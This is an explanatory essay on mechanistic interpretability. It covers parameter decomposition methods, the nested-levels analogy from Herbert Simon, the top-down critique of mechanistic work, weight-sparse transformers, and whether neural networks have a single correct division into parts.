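The researchers would like more robustness than this, but not complete robustness. In a network with superposition, each inactive circuit adds a little noise to the output. The noise normally cancels, but a search can remove the circuits that push the output one way, so the noise from the rest adds up. This is the difference described earlier between 1,000 weak couplings with random signs and 1,000 with the same sign. A correct decomposition could therefore still fail the strictest test.

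It's unclear how much of the damage this explains. To stop the search from exploiting noise on individual inputs, the researchers made it use the same mask settings for all 128 passages in a batch, and it still reached 40.2. But with tens of thousands of settings to adjust, the search may still have exploited noise specific to those passages. Applying the same masks to new text would help test this, since a real flaw in the decomposition should cause damage there too.

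The results support separability on average but not in the worst case. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest asking which removals someone would want to make. A researcher who removes a model's knowledge of biology, for example, is unlikely to choose a combination that happens to line up the noise. That's a reasonable standard for ordinary editing, though it doesn't guarantee that a particular edit is safe. Goodfire's plain-language explainer is more confident. It concludes that "we've found real, computational structure" and lists four properties, including that the subcomponents "still behave like the original model". This is true under random masks but not under the worst ones.

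### Do the pieces add up?

APD, SPD and VPD all assume weight linearity, meaning that a network's weights are a sum of pieces that can each do their own job alone. A small example shows how this can fail. Take the earlier arrangement of three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart, and a matrix that multiplies every input by 5. The obvious way to split it is into three rank-one pieces, one for each feature, that each multiply by 5 along that feature's direction. But the directions overlap, so the sum of the pieces multiplies by 7.5:

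| | Matrix |
|---|---|
| Original | (5, 0; 0, 5) |
| First piece | (5, 0; 0, 0) |
| Second piece | (1.25, −2.17; −2.17, 3.75) |
| Third piece | (1.25, 2.17; 2.17, 3.75) |
| Sum of the pieces | (7.5, 0; 0, 7.5) |

Reducing each piece's strength from 5 to 10/3 corrects the sum, but then no piece is enough on its own. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, its piece contributes 10/3 and the other two contribute the remaining 5/3. All three pieces are needed whenever any feature is present, so the split has no benefit.

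One reply is that this matrix contains only one mechanism, because it treats every input the same way. No matrix could lose its effect on one of these features and keep its effect on the other two. The three directions sum to zero, so any matrix that multiplies two of them by 5 must also multiply the third by 5. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* similarly says that APD should use a single component to describe any layer that simply applies one linear map, however many features pass through it.

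That covers the example but not networks in general, where nonlinear functions can make one input's effect depend on the others. Theorists have designed networks that run many circuits in superposition, with weights that are exactly the sum of the circuits' weights, but training might not produce such networks.

VPD provides a partial test on a trained model. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, so the sum alone proves little. The more informative results are that the pieces add up almost exactly to the original weights and that about 205 of them per token can recover much of the model's performance. But loss increases when only those pieces remain, and the worst masks damage performance, which suggests that weight linearity is at best approximate here.

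### Larger models

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, so *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the parts that handle chosen inputs. Christensen and Riggs had tried something similar in November 2025 by running SPD on isolated prompts in small transformers. Training on those prompts alone doesn't constrain what the components do on other text, so removing a component can have unpredictable side effects. The targeted method therefore also trains on ordinary text, and a catch-all component for each matrix holds whatever isn't needed for the chosen inputs.

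Vigouroux and Sharkey first used this to extract the parts of the four-layer model that handle CSS, a language for styling web pages. The extraction took about 7% of the computation of the full VPD decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these diverged from the original by about 0.6 on CSS, but by at least 2 on every other language tested.

Next, they studied a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The model had memorized that Python programmers usually import the packages numpy and pandas as "np" and "pd". Removing the relevant subcomponents erased either abbreviation, with a typical divergence below 0.01 on other text. When the researchers swapped the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents, the model abbreviated numpy to "pd" and pandas to "np".

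This is some of the best evidence for weak interaction in a language model, because training had not optimized for the swap and the researchers checked for side effects on ordinary text. But short memorized phrases are an easy case. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that a network may have several mechanisms for the same task, and their method could miss some by leaving them in the catch-all component.

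In September, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) worked with much larger models in *Weights Read and Write Features*, including Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. They decomposed a single weight matrix in each model. Their method learns sparse features from the activations and uses each feature to switch one rank-one piece of the matrix on or off. It trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output, so it doesn't need to pass a training signal back from the end of a deep model.

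To test whether the pieces were interpretable, they gave a language model five examples, four that activated the same piece and one that activated a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For a matrix in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, the language model picked correctly 62% of the time with their method and 20% with VPD, which is no better than guessing. Some of that gap could be due to tuning, since VPD's developers say several of its settings need adjusting for each new model.

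Cao and colleagues don't require the pieces to add up to the original weights or to be removable in any combination. When they added VPD's losses for these properties, the effects were mixed or negative. Their results therefore support the claim that large models have interpretable pieces more strongly than the claim that those pieces interact weakly. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach, so parameter decomposition has been scaled to larger models partly by going back to working with activations.

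## Do networks have nested levels, and is there one right way to divide them?

The methods covered so far return flat lists of features or subcomponents, which researchers have to group if they want larger units. Simon expected complex systems to have more structure than a flat list, and explained why in a parable.

Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, each make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers often interrupt them by phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds subassemblies of about ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When interrupted, Hora loses only the subassembly in progress.

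Suppose Tempus and Hora each have a 1% chance of being interrupted whenever they add a part. Tempus finishes a watch in only about 40 of every million attempts, and he loses about 100 parts' worth of work at each interruption. Hora must complete 111 assemblies per watch, but nine attempts in ten succeed, and he loses only about five parts' worth of work at each interruption. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long. An exact count gives about 2,000, because Tempus adds some 2.3 million parts per finished watch and Hora about 1,170. Simon didn't take the number seriously. He was arguing that hierarchies are common in nature because they "have the time to evolve".

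Simon's example of a safe fits network training better than his example of watchmaking. Training adjusts all the weights slightly at every step, and a half-learned skill doesn't usually fall apart when the next example arrives. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs only about 500. The clicks let the burglar keep partial progress, as subassemblies did for Hora.

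### Skills that build on other skills

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) ran an experiment that amounts to adding and removing signals of partial progress. It grew out of the quanta hypothesis, the conjecture that a network's abilities consist of many discrete skills and that it learns the most frequently needed ones first. In an earlier toy task with independent skills, networks learned the common skills first, while their average loss followed a smooth power law like that seen in language models.

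*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) suggests why such skills might barely interfere during training. The weights useful for a common skill change much faster than those for a rare one, so the network has nearly learned one skill before it starts learning the next. This resembles Simon's building, where the temperature evens out within each room long before it does across the building. But the explanation is partly speculative, and a network that learns two skills at different times may still store them in the same place.

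In the new task, some skills depend on others. Each input is a string of 68 bits. Four of them are switches, and each switch has its own four bits among the remaining 64. If one switch is on, the network has to output whether the number of ones among that switch's bits is odd or even. If all four are on, it has to do the same for all 16 of their bits together. Knowing 15 of the 16 reveals nothing about the answer, so a network trained on the large problem alone gets no feedback for partial progress.

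Of 40 networks trained on equal shares of the four small problems and the large one, 27 learned the large problem within 2 billion examples, usually within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on the large problem learned it, even though they saw up to five times as many examples of it.

The likely explanation is that a network first works out the four small answers and then combines them. Consistent with this, networks with two hidden layers learned faster than those with one. But 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer also succeeded, and Michaud and colleagues note that part of the benefit must come from something other than combining early results in later layers. They also call the task fairly contrived. The experiment shows that training can produce stable intermediate forms, but not how often this happens on real data.

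### Learning in stages without separating

Skills that a network learned in stages may still be hard to separate. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of skills, each with three small problems and a fourth that combined them. They then removed the neurons that mattered least to one family's combined problem. Accuracy on that problem fell quickly, although some retraining could restore it. Even after they had removed as many neurons as this skill could tolerate, retraining often restored part of the other family's skill as well. How entangled the two skills were depended heavily on the network's random initialization.

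The researchers call this nonlocality, meaning that a skill spans many neurons that also serve other skills. They found something similar in Llama-3.2-1B, an open language model with about 1 billion parameters, when they tried to keep only its ability to predict Python code. After moderate retraining, removing components at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python.

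Extra training with a penalty that pushes whole neurons' weights towards zero did separate the toy skills. The researchers could then remove more neurons while keeping one combined skill, and retraining no longer brought back the other. However, the penalty may have created that separation, in which case the result is little evidence about the original network's structure.

The nonlocality result is also about neurons, which may be the wrong units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) looks for separation between computations by three increasingly permissive standards. The strictest requires different computations to use different neurons. The next requires them to use different sets of directions after a rotation of the activation space, and the loosest allows a more general linear map. Many vision, language and other networks failed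 the strictest standard but passed a looser one. Removing whole neurons would miss that kind of separation.

### Two meanings of "level"

Michaud and colleagues describe features as computed from one another hierarchically. For example, the car detector in *Zoom In* combines windows and wheels. This differs somewhat from Simon's hierarchy, in which each part belongs to one larger part, as a cubicle belongs to one room. A wheel feature could contribute to detectors for cars, bicycles and trains, so it isn't inside any of them. Dependence between features gives a network an order of computation, but not necessarily larger parts that someone could study as units.

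The neuroscientist David Marr used "level" in another sense, to distinguish the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the hardware that runs the algorithm. These are three descriptions of the same whole, so a system could have all three without having separable parts.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, cite both Simon and Marr, and credit Marr with the principle, close to Simon's, that large computations should consist of modules as nearly independent as the task allows. They use these ideas to argue for a new kind of AI system, built from reusable mechanisms. They argue that training has to encourage explanatory structure, because researchers can't rely on extracting it afterwards. Part of their evidence is that some models predict the orbits of planets accurately without having learned Newton's laws. That's a good reason not to treat a model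 as a theory of the world, but a network could have perfectly separable parts and still learn incorrect physics.

*Atomic Units of X* (2026) also cites the watchmakers, to illustrate the resilience of systems made from reusable parts. These AI papers cite Simon by name, but they use his work as a source of design principles, so evidence about levels in trained networks has to come from elsewhere.

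### The case for working from the top down

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott say they think the search for small parts is a mistake. They describe networks as complex systems with countless weak nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components. They think AI researchers should start from large-scale patterns, just as meteorologists predict the weather without tracing every molecule.

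They also argue that if a paragraph could explain a model's weights, which can take up terabytes, a far smaller model should be able to do the same job. A shorter explanation, they argue, will leave out unusual cases, where safety problems often arise. They cite a months-long study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, in which the components that researchers had identified for a task did worse when the task's format changed slightly. They add that models often behave much the same after entire layers are removed, which suggests to them that the organization of the components matters more than the components themselves.

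The weak connections are the most serious of these problems because their effects can add up, as may have happened in the worst-case searches against VPD.

The argument from size is weaker, because an explanation of one output doesn't have to cover the whole model if the network uses only a few of its parts on each input. Michaud and colleagues hope that a network's computation on any one task reduces to something simpler, even if its computation over all its data is complex. VPD's results make this hope reasonable for a small model. But explaining outputs one at a time doesn't deal with unusual cases, because someone who has explained a thousand outputs still doesn't know which parts the network will use on the next input. Michaud and colleagues also raise the possibility that intelligence comes from a single unified algorithm, in which case there may be no simpler piece to extract for each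 task.

Models survive the loss of a layer, perhaps because the layer does little on the inputs in question, as sparse use would predict. Another possibility is that other layers do the same work and make up for the loss, so that removing one layer at a time hides what each contributes. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to check whether the effect of removing a layer depends on which other layers are present.

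Meteorologists can ignore molecules because temperature and pressure summarize them, much as a room's average temperature summarizes the temperatures in its cubicles. Both camps could be read as relying on near-decomposability and disagreeing only about the level at which it holds. One camp would be using Simon's short-run proposition to study parts in isolation, and the other would be using his long-run proposition to ignore the parts' details. Simon saw no conflict, writing that "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist".

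But an average can summarize how the rest of a system affects one component even when the system has no separable parts. Suppose Simon's building has no rooms, and each of its 1,000 cubicles exchanges heat equally with every other. Each cubicle's temperature then changes in proportion to its difference from the building's average. The other cubicles affect it only in aggregate, even though there is no intermediate group of cubicles to isolate.

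A researcher who only wants to predict a model's overall behavior may not need near-decomposability, but one who wants to change that behavior usually does. Hendrycks and Hiscott favor representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, for example to make a model more honest. This is useful only if it leaves most of the model's other abilities unchanged, so relying on it assumes weak interaction at a higher level.

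*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) tests for separation at that level too, by splitting classifiers into smaller components that each handle some of the classes. The components must overlap little and agree with the original model near its decision boundary, where a small change to the input flips the answer. Language transformers largely passed, but vision models often failed. The curve detectors in *Zoom In* come from a vision model, so a network might well have separable parts at one level and not at another.

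### Building separability in

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to train networks that would be easier to take apart. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they kept fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and lacks the many small weights that complicate ordinary networks.

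They then wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the network fixed at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. Disabling a circuit while leaving everything else intact severely damaged performance on its task.

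The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A circuit that tracks nested brackets is less isolated, with 283 connections from its six channels.

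The bracket circuit led to a successful prediction. It estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause errors. Long lists did cause errors, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable ability. Leo Gao, the first author, calls this a "terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, but values the method because it guarantees that interactions are sparse. Larger models had a better trade-off between ability and interpretability, but it was difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, reports that it still is.

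Most of the surviving weights are also hard to interpret individually. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights and had a language model write a short rule for when each one matters. They then restored each weight only where its rule applied, which should recover most of the lost performance if the rule is right. On new text, rules reliably passed this test for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights sampled in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones.

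Even a readable circuit may not be the one the model uses. In February 2026, Jacob Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated OpenAI's main results but presented evidence of this problem. The search looks for a small circuit that gets the task right when all other nodes are frozen at their averages, but the full network could get it right in another way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes this way is an imperfect test.

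Success with sparse models wouldn't show that ordinary networks are separable either, because the training method forces most connections to be absent. Two versions of a computation can also look very different. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. For 14 of 15 test prompts, 50 or fewer neurons could reproduce the model's prediction, with a median of 12. They then trained an ordinary MLP to imitate a sparse one, and each neuron in the imitation mixed about 150 of the original neurons.

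Gao and colleagues found some early evidence of a connection between sparse and ordinary networks. They trained a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an ordinary four-layer model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. The test shows that a sparse description can help control an ordinary network, but because they trained the sparse model to match the ordinary one, it doesn't show that the ordinary network divides that way on its own.

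### Is there one right division?

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single true set of parts. In biology, a neuron's firing is a simple activity at one level, but at the level below it has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. They treat neither level as more real than the other, so they also reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge that mechanistic research is reductionist. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand, so feature splitting needn't be a failure.

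This is persuasive when one division nests inside another, as cells do inside organs, but harder to accept when two divisions cut across each other. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders. If so, sparsity can't be the reason to prefer one division over the other.

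Sometimes one of the rival explanations is wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network whose logical steps are known in advance. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps and still match the network's behavior. But if an experimenter changed an intermediate step in the real chain, the output could change in a way the one-step version couldn't explain, because it lacks that step. Pluralists can agree that this version is worse, since intervention is one of their criteria.

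Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that there is no right division, because methods can miss one that exists. Korznikov and colleagues built a sparse model in which they know exactly which neurons produce each MLP's output. They gave a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder the correct number of units and the correct number active at once. Both methods still missed much of the division built into the model. The transcoder's closest matches to the real neurons' output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71, and the autoencoder's had an average of 0.47.
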